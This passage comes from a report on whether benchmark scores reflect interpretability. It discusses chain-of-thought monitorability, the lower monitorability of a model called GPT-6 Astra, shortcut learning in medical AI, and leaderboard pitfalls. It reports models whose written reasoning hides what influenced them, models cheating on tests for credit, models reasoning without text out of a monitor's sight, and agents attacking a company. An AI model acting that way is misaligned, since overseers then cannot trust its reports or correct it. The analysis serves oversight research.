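- The model solves a problem that has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
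- The model produces something that software can check, such as a program that passes its tests by cheating, and the monitor has to predict what the check will find.

In its basic form, the score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches 100% but clears none, so it scores 0. Tossing a coin gives 0.25.

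Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rate the chain-of-thought text itself instead. A language model judges whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer (coverage). The frontier models they tested in 2025 scored high on both. But a text can be complete and easy to follow without being the reason for the answer, so this measure can't replace tests that compare the text with behaviour.

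Tests with hints show that a model's written explanation can omit something that influenced its answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers at Anthropic found in April 2025 that when models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These figures may exaggerate the problem. Exame also cites a 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

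### Paying for more readable reasoning

In OpenAI's December 2025 tests, monitors generally did better when the model wrote more, and much better when they could read its reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. A buyer can therefore often get a system that is easier to monitor by paying for longer reasoning. OpenAI noted that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation. It called this extra computation a monitorability tax.

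For example, suppose a large model with short reasoning solves 70% of a company's tasks at $1 each, and its monitor scores 0.50. A smaller model with long reasoning also solves 70%, and its monitor scores 0.70, but each task costs $2. The tax is $1 per task. If the company can't spend more than $1 per task, it has to shorten the small model's reasoning, and the tax is then the tasks that model no longer solves. A leaderboard that shows only the share of tasks solved would rank the two models equal if the company pays the $2, and would rank the large, less readable model higher if it doesn't.

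Extra text can also make a monitor worse. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say how many records the comparison included or why the monitor did worse. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, and a plausible written justification might also persuade an otherwise suspicious monitor. Whatever the cause, a measure of monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model.

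### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Written reasoning is also a slow way to compute. Each token a model writes is a choice from a vocabulary, and with 200,000 items to choose from, it carries at most 18 bits of information. The model makes that choice using a hidden vector that may contain thousands of numbers, and most of the vector's content is left out of the text. A model that could pass the whole vector to its next step might reason better for the same money.

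Looped transformers do more of their computation in hidden vectors. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) explains that an ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once, while a looped one sends it through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. The extra passes produce no text. If a network has 60 layers and runs 20 of them four times, each token goes through 120 layers' worth of computation, although the network is no larger. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

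OpenAI used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Other critics worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might take the method further.

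Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He and his colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote Korbak et al. (2025).

OpenAI is "quite confident" that its architecture didn't cause one worrying change in Astra, a greater ability to control what its reasoning text looks like. But it reports that this ability rose together with Astra's ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI's later study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. So looping might still make a model harder to monitor by helping it reason without text, even if OpenAI is right that the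 architecture didn't increase Astra's control over its reasoning text.

### GPT-6 Astra: higher scores, lower monitorability

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed, and acknowledges that it is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At most lengths of reasoning, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra. Most of the overall gap came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, sometimes nearly empty, that left out what the monitor needed.

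The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it didn't close in every case. In one test with health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning read as if it had reached them independently. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. Monitors that saw everything still did worse overall with Astra than with Sol.

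Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra is also better at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as a rule to use only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it complied in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the lack of this skill as a reason to trust the chain of thought, because a model that can't adjust its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either.

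OpenAI decided to release Astra mainly because it behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But a model that is harder to monitor will receive fewer flags for the same conduct. If each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's violations but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. A drop in detection that large seems unlikely for serious violations, which OpenAI says are often obvious from the actions alone, but a smaller drop could account for some of the difference.

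Judging by two later models, such comparisons go out of date quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *AI #192* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped a broad index of model capability in October 2026, so OpenAI's results may not describe the current leader.

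### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores rank

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to discover by playing. The score depends on how few moves the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two record scores for Astra on the games reserved for testing, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the runs used different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and carries information from one move to the next.

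The Standard harness is the same for every developer. It lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, which anyone running the test can read. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't see, and condenses long histories instead of dropping old material.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
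| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 37-point gap between the two best scores can't be attributed to readability alone, because the harnesses differ in other ways too. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that when a harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move, the model had to work out the game afresh every time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Most of that gain probably came from better memory, which doesn't require secrecy. If OpenAI let ARC Prize read the stored reasoning, the same run could earn the same score and be open to inspection.

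OpenAI has commercial reasons to hide Astra's reasoning. Kahn notes that doing so makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on that reasoning. In Rudin's terms, the stored reasoning would then be a black box because it is secret, not because it is complex. OpenAI's monitors can read Astra's chain of thought, but a hospital that bought access might not be able to, so a leaderboard column for monitorability would also have to list who can read the reasoning.

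Visible notes aren't always legible either. Astra filled its notes with its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". A person who knows the game can decode this with some effort, but a measure like Emmons and colleagues' might rate it below plain English.

The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing developers' models under equal conditions. A customer running Astra with OpenAI's own settings should expect something closer to 99.9% on games like these. ARC Prize plans to publish both scores, clearly labelled. Neither score measures how well anyone could tell what Astra was doing during the games.

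### When scores and readability rise together

Within a single model, benchmark score and monitorability often improve together. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum, and OpenAI found in separate tests that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. With the Provider Adapter, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the maximum setting was the cheapest. The whole test cost $17,332 at the maximum and $23,457 with reasoning set to none. If longer reasoning also helps monitors on these games, the monitorability tax with the Provider Adapter would be about one point of score and no extra money. Nobody has published a measurement of monitorability on these games.

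Monitoring tends to get harder with each generation of models, because stronger models need to write out less of their reasoning. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. AISI reached a similar view from its own testing, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

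Models can become more capable without becoming harder to monitor. When Gao and colleagues made sparse transformers larger, the models became both more capable and more readable, and Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's. OpenAI is also studying ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly, without relying on what the model writes. But some of the evidence that the most capable models are getting harder to read comes from a developer with a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion, which makes that evidence more credible.

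### What would settle the question

For images, researchers should repeat Koh's comparison with current networks and give the ordinary network the same concept labels as the bottleneck model. They should also restrict the concepts to yes/no values, so that leakage can't inflate the bottleneck model's score. Medical images are the best place to start, because doctors already have lists of what to look for. If the gap between the two models' scores stayed near zero, as it did for knee X-rays, hospitals would have little reason to accept an ordinary network for that kind of image.

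For language, Guide Labs or an independent laboratory could train pairs of models, one readable and one ordinary, with the same data and computation at four or five sizes. Readable models might eventually compete at the frontier if the gap between them and ordinary models narrowed with size, but would remain research tools if it widened. Outsiders would also have to check that suppressing a concept has the effect its label implies.

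Nobody can currently train an otherwise identical but readable version of a frontier model, but a developer could train pairs of smaller models that differ only in whether they use looping, then compare their scores and monitorability. For each released model, the developer could publish the score and monitorability side by side at every reasoning setting, using the same tasks and the same monitor. Outside evaluators would need access to the full reasoning to verify these figures.

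These tests need more cases of misbehaviour than developers usually report. Evaluators would need about 1,100 violations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a monitor's catch rate from 80% to 75%. OpenAI reports results for some of its tests with as few as three violations. With enough cases, a buyer could see whether a model that scores two points higher also has violations that go unnoticed twice as often.

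## Does a higher benchmark score mean better performance in use?

A benchmark score predicts performance in use only if the test cases resemble the cases the system will be used on. Developers often take their test cases from the same records as their training cases. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* describes this as the usual practice for software that reads chest X-rays. A hospital that buys the top-scoring model will use it on other patients, with other equipment, some years later. If opaque models lose more accuracy under these new conditions than interpretable ones, a small lead for the opaque models on a leaderboard could vanish or reverse.

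### X-rays that revealed the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and NIH. It had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

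The higher figure was misleading even for the hospitals it came from. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined score could exceed both because 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. As a result, about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the other images came from NIH.

Suppose a model ignores the lungs and rates every Mount Sinai image as high risk and every NIH image as low risk. Mount Sinai supplied 92% of the pneumonia cases and NIH supplied 80% of the other images, so a random pneumonia case outranks a random image without pneumonia with a probability of 0.92 × 0.80, or about 0.74. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

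Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the two hospitals' images apart, and it was right for 30,436 of 30,450. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an image could be used to identify the hospital even without the token.

To test whether networks exploit such clues, Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a network on each. Every sample had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the cases were split more unevenly between the two hospitals in some samples than in others.

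| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The five networks' ranking by score at the source hospitals is the exact reverse of their ranking in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each AUC there has a margin of error of almost 0.1, and the order of neighbouring rows means little. But all four networks trained on uneven data did significantly worse in Indiana than at the source hospitals, while the network trained on balanced data did about equally well in both.

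In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) reported a similar problem. Researchers had often taken their training images of COVID-19 patients from one collection and those of other people from another. Networks trained this way had an AUC of about 0.99 on images from the same sources but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues used post-hoc methods to see what the networks relied on, and the evidence pointed partly to text markers at the edge of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders.

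They also warned that testing at other sites can miss a shortcut that works at every site. In an example from Zech and colleagues, a network trained on old X-rays may learn to detect a collapsed lung by looking for the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. The network could score well on any hospital's archives, yet miss the emergency patients who most need a diagnosis, because nobody has treated them yet. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records also reflects treatment that many hospitals give.

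### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the X-ray experiment, using the shortcut raised the score, but sometimes a model scores the same whether or not it uses one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied training procedures they called underspecified, which can produce many models with equal scores on held-out data but different behaviour elsewhere. Breiman's Rashomon effect also concerns equally good models, but he worried about which variables they use, whereas D'Amour and colleagues looked at what happens when conditions change.

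Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, to name objects in photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training images. On ordinary test photographs, all the copies were right about 76% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A developer comparing the copies' ordinary test scores would learn almost nothing about which one works best on poor-quality images.

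D'Amour and colleagues call such altered tests stress tests. They saw the same pattern in networks that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. Copies that did equally well on pictures from familiar cameras differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

Readable models can be underspecified too, and D'Amour and colleagues begin with one. A basic model of an epidemic has two unknowns: β, the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, the number of infected people after t days is roughly

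I(t) = I(0) × e^((β − 1/D)t)

Case counts from the first weeks therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. This difference is 0.2 if β is 0.30 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.45 and D is 4. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 12%, so a hospital planning its beds needs to know which is right.

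Anyone who can read the formula can see that the early counts will never be enough to settle this, and that someone should measure how long patients stay infectious. No one can learn what to measure by reading the millions of weights in a retina network, so its developers have to guess which conditions might change and test each one.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals. The software includes a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the model despite little independent evidence that it worked.

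Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Epic's own documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In Michigan it was 0.63. Scaled to 1,000 hospital stays, the results at the cut-off they examined were:

| Per 1,000 stays | Number |
|---|---|
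| Patients with sepsis | 66 |
| Patients who set off an alert | 181 |
| Alerts for patients with sepsis | 22 |
| Sepsis cases with no alert | 44 |

The model missed two thirds of the cases, and seven out of eight alerts were false. Only about 5 of the 22 correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so the staff had already recognised most of the others. Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model to their own patients before relying on it.

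The model was a penalised logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of facts about the patient, fitted with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. A doctor could read a model of this type if Epic published the weights, so it was a black box only because Epic kept them secret.

Publishing the formula might have quickly exposed one weakness. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such information across more than 77,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out predictions made after doctors had begun to test or treat for it, the AUC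 fell to 0.47, no better than chance.

In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Neither Epic's original AUC nor Michigan's figure applies to a model that each hospital trains separately, so each hospital would have to measure the AUC of its own version.

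Many other products have reached hospitals on weak evidence. *Stop comparing spells* (Mangalam and Kiyono, 2026) cites analyses which found that the US regulator had authorised many medical devices based on old records from a single site.

### Tables from new places and later dates

*TabArena* uses only random splits, so it can't show how its ranking would change in a new hospital or a later year. BeyondArena, the leaderboard that *Beyond IID* introduced in June 2026, uses a random split for 103 tables, a temporal split for 21 and a grouped split for 18. In a temporal split, every test row is later than every training row. In a grouped split, all the rows from one person, hospital or country go into either the training set or the test set.

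The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on how the model will be used. A bank that wants to find past fraud can test its model on a random sample of past transactions. If it wants to stop fraud as it happens, it has to test on transactions made after those in the training set, because a random split would let the model train on transactions later than some it is tested on. In one dataset of 195 voice recordings used to detect Parkinson's disease, each person's recordings should be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a model could do well by recognising a person's voice.

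For two of the grouped tables, the organisers also tried random splits. About a quarter of model pairs changed order on one table, and about a fifth on the other. These are the most direct comparisons in the study because only the split changed, but two tables are too few to show how often changing the split reorders models.

Across all the tables, the leading model also differed by type of split. TabICLv2, a pretrained network, ranked first on random splits, while RealMLP, which learns each table from scratch, ranked first on temporal and grouped splits. The temporal result is mostly due to table size, since 57% of the tables with temporal splits have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. After the organisers controlled for size, temporal splits made no measurable difference to the pretrained networks, but grouped splits still lowered the best pretrained network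 by about six places out of 28.

The grouped ranking is also uncertain. With only 18 tables, the organisers could reliably separate 18 of the 351 pairs of entries, compared with 265 on the random splits.

Newer networks have narrowed the gap. *TabPFN-3.5*, a developer's report from September 2026, acknowledges that networks trained on each table still lead on grouped, temporal and large data. But on tables with up to 100,000 rows, the new model matches the best of them on grouped and temporal splits. The comparison is not quite equal, because on some tables the developers gave the model group labels that the leaderboard's usual procedure removes.

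The top models on all three kinds of split are opaque. The most readable models on BeyondArena are linear and logistic regression, and they seem to lose by less there than on TabArena. In the October 2026 figures that Cheng and colleagues printed, the best linear entry trails XGBoost with default settings by 92 Elo points on BeyondArena and by 221 on TabArena. It should beat XGBoost on about 37% of BeyondArena tables and 22% of TabArena tables. But most BeyondArena tables also have random splits, and the two benchmarks contain different data, so the splits may not explain the smaller gap.

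The gain is also too small to make linear models competitive. They trail the BeyondArena leader by 521 points, which means they would be expected to beat it about 5% of the time. In the June results, the three linear entries together had the best score on only about 6 of the 142 tables. The list doesn't include an EBM, which might do better.

### A score that depends on reading the runs

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a language model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length of a task is how long skilled people take to do it. METR records these times for a set of tasks, tests which tasks the model completes, and estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve of the model's success rate against task length.

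In June 2026, METR published estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon that depended on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, meaning that it got credit by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's success rate drops by 5 percentage points each time task length doubles. If the model cheats in 23% of its runs, counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the task length at which it succeeds half the time by 4.6 doublings, a factor of about 24. A small disagreement over what counts as cheating can therefore change the estimate a lot.

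Nobody can choose between these estimates without examining the runs. An evaluator might accept a model's use of an existing program that solves the task, but not its use of a file containing the answers. Software that checks only the final result can't distinguish the two. A model that is harder to monitor could also earn a higher score because evaluators miss more of its cheating.

Evaluators can do this without an interpretable model if they have a full record of what the model did and, preferably, its written reasoning. A leaderboard could show the lowest and highest estimates, along with the share of runs in which evaluators found cheating. A buyer would then know how much of the model's apparent ability depends on a judgement about its conduct.

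### Submitting the luckiest version

A score can also mislead because developers choose what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by visitors' votes, and publish only the score they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

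Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions each have a true rating of 1,300, and chance variation in the votes gives each measured rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured rating will be about 1,320 on average. If another company submitted only one version of an equally good model, it would be rated about 1,300. A reader comparing the two ratings would expect the higher-rated model to win 53% of their matches, when it would really win 50%.

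This gain would disappear if the organisers discarded the earlier votes and used only those cast after the release. But if the versions differ in style, the company will tend to pick the one that voters like best. That version would keep its advantage on the leaderboard even with new votes, though it may not help somebody who wants correct answers.

Inspecting the winning model would not reveal how many other versions its developer had tried. Organisers could prevent developers from testing many versions privately and reporting only the best score by limiting private tests or publishing the score of every version tested. Neither measure reduces accuracy, and both work equally well for interpretable and opaque models.

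### Would interpretable models have done better?

The sepsis model is the clearest evidence that a model with a simple form can still fail in a new hospital. Even a published formula can mislead people. Doctors measure the QT interval on a heart trace to judge the risk of a dangerous rhythm. Because the interval shortens as the heart speeds up, they correct it for heart rate. Mangalam and Kiyono point out that Bazett's formula, which divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats, overcorrects at high heart rates.

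For a patient with a QT interval of 360 milliseconds and a heart rate of 100 beats a minute, or 0.6 seconds between beats, Bazett's formula gives a corrected interval of 360/√0.6, or 465 milliseconds. Fridericia's formula, which uses the cube root, gives 427. A doctor might withhold a drug based on the first number and prescribe it based on the second. Any medical student could check the arithmetic, but Mangalam and Kiyono say clinicians often accept the machine's number without knowing which formula it uses. They conclude that a model can be easy to read and still misrepresent how the body works.

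External testing has also exposed serious failures without anyone looking inside the model. Testing the pneumonia network on the Indiana X-rays showed that its score was too high, and Wong and colleagues counted the cases Epic's model missed without using its weights. This supports London's view that developers should test systems widely before hospitals rely on them.

However, an external test may show that a model has failed without showing why. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that a network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger, more recent set of images. The researchers considered image date, vaccination, age, sex and disease severity, but could say only that the network might not generalise well.

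A score can also change because of the test rather than the model. The network in *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology* had AUCs 5% to 11% higher on outside images. The researchers traced the gain to the labels, because the doctors who labelled the outside images agreed with one another more often. A hospital might have taken the higher score as proof that the network worked well everywhere, when it had partly been tested on clearer cases.

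Inspecting the data can reveal problems that aren't obvious from a score or a model's formula. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. They noticed only after looking through the images that the two departments used machines from different makers and that the hospital stored one department's images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use the department as a clue to pneumonia within a single hospital.

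External testing works best against errors that change from place to place, such as relying on a hospital's metal token. Inspecting the model is more useful against errors that are the same everywhere, such as using an antibiotic order to predict what a doctor already suspects. How useful each safeguard is depends on how common each kind of error is, and nobody has a reliable count.

### Testing the safeguards against each other

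Researchers could compare the safeguards by planting errors in some of a large set of clinical models. Some models would rely on a clue found in only one hospital, others would rely on a treatment that all hospitals give, and the rest would have no planted error. One group of reviewers would read the models and their documentation. A second group would see only the predictions, but could test the models on patients from several other hospitals. A third group would both read the models and documentation and run the tests. All three groups should have the same budget, and the researchers should count false alarms as well as errors found.

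If one safeguard catches 60% of the errors and another 75%, the researchers would need about 150 faulty models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should use models that people can read, and repeat the test with opaque models and post-hoc explanations. Otherwise, even if people catch many errors by reading the model, the test would not show whether a hospital needs an interpretable model or only a better explanation of an opaque one.

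Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so hospitals should also keep a public record of each model they withdraw, what was wrong with it, and how someone found the fault. If external tests catch nearly all the faults that people find by reading a model, a hospital can choose the more accurate model and spend its money on testing. If people reading a model regularly find harmful faults that every external test misses, the hospital has a reason to accept a slightly lower score for a model its doctors can read.

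## Do people decide better when they can inspect the model?

A readable model is useful only if somebody reads it and acts better as a result. That person might be a developer looking for faults before release, an auditor checking the system for a regulator, or someone deciding a single case, such as a doctor or loan officer. A developer may have weeks to study the model and can change it, while a doctor may have a few minutes and can only follow or override the prediction. Researchers have mostly tested people deciding single cases, and have found little benefit from inspection.

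### Pricing flats with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression model. Everyone who had this help saw the same eight facts and the same predicted price for each flat. The only differences were whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether participants saw its formula or just its answer.

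In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 flats and then priced 12 more. For each of the 12, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. A control group had no model.

People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact version's predictions, even though on ordinary flats people would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

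The last flat, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, tested whether people would notice a mistake. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them do worse. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants got a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the formula again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference among those who got it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from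 the flat itself.

The participants were not property experts, and they earned a flat fee regardless of accuracy. A surveyor with a reputation to protect might read the formula more carefully. But the experiments show that people can understand a model well enough to predict its output and still fail to notice when it is wrong.

Even that understanding depends on the model's size. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output by hand and say how it would change if an input changed slightly. Researchers usually call all the types of model tested interpretable, but people made more mistakes as the calculation took more operations.

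Bell and colleagues (2022) measured both accuracy and users' understanding in two public-policy settings. Users tried to predict a model's output and name its most important input, and they rated how well they understood the model. The opaque models could be as easy to understand as the interpretable ones, and extra information sometimes confused people. Bell and colleagues therefore reject the claims that greater accuracy requires less understanding and that simple models are always easier to understand. If a leaderboard rated inspectability by type of model, without testing users, its ratings could easily be wrong. However, a user can name the most important input without knowing how the model combines the others, so these tests may not measure what a developer learns from reading a whole model.

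### Doctors and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model deliberately given a systematic bias. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw explanations, which showed the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

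| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they used the biased model, and explanations reduced that loss by only about two points. The reduction could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that explanations help against a biased model, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without the model.

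According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The highlighted bones were a reason to distrust the prediction, but few clinicians seem to have done so.

Explanations have also added little when people already had good predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map of the regions that mattered. The 0.8-point gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. In another of the eight, 118 people preferred explanations that showed how an image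 would have to change to get a different result. They reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction, but they weren't clinicians, and satisfaction doesn't show that people decide better.

Some results are more favourable. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians were more accurate with explanations, but the AI's advice was right in every case. A clinician who always followed it would have got a perfect score, so the study can't show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

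*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* comes closer to testing that. On some tasks, participants working unaided and the AI were both wrong, but the explanations of the AI's wrong predictions led people to the right answer. This shows that an explanation can help even when the prediction is wrong. But because people had first got these tasks wrong, changing their answers could not lower their accuracy. To find the overall effect, researchers also have to count the tasks people got right unaided.

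### Why developers may gain more than doctors

A doctor who inspects a model's prediction can still accept a wron​g one or override a right one. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. If an explanation helps doctors catch 30 of the 100 errors but also leads them to override 30 of the 900 correct predictions, the two effects cancel out. At this level of accuracy, the explanation helps only if the rate at which doctors override correct predictions is less than one ninth of the rate at which they catch errors. This limit falls as models improve, and would be one ninety-ninth for a model that is right 99% of the time.

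A developer can test a suspected fault on held-out data before changing anything, so a false alarm wastes her time but harms no patient. A repair also applies to every later case. In the flat experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the formula, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and used this to design the flats that fooled their participants. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. The formula that helped them find its weakness misled people who were pricing one flat after another. The doctors who could delete or redraw the asthma term in the pneumonia model were also doing a developer's job.

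The evidence on developers therefore favours inspection, but most of it is researchers' accounts of their own work. These accounts show that inspecting a model can expose a serious fault, but not how often it does or how many faults the same people would have found by testing.

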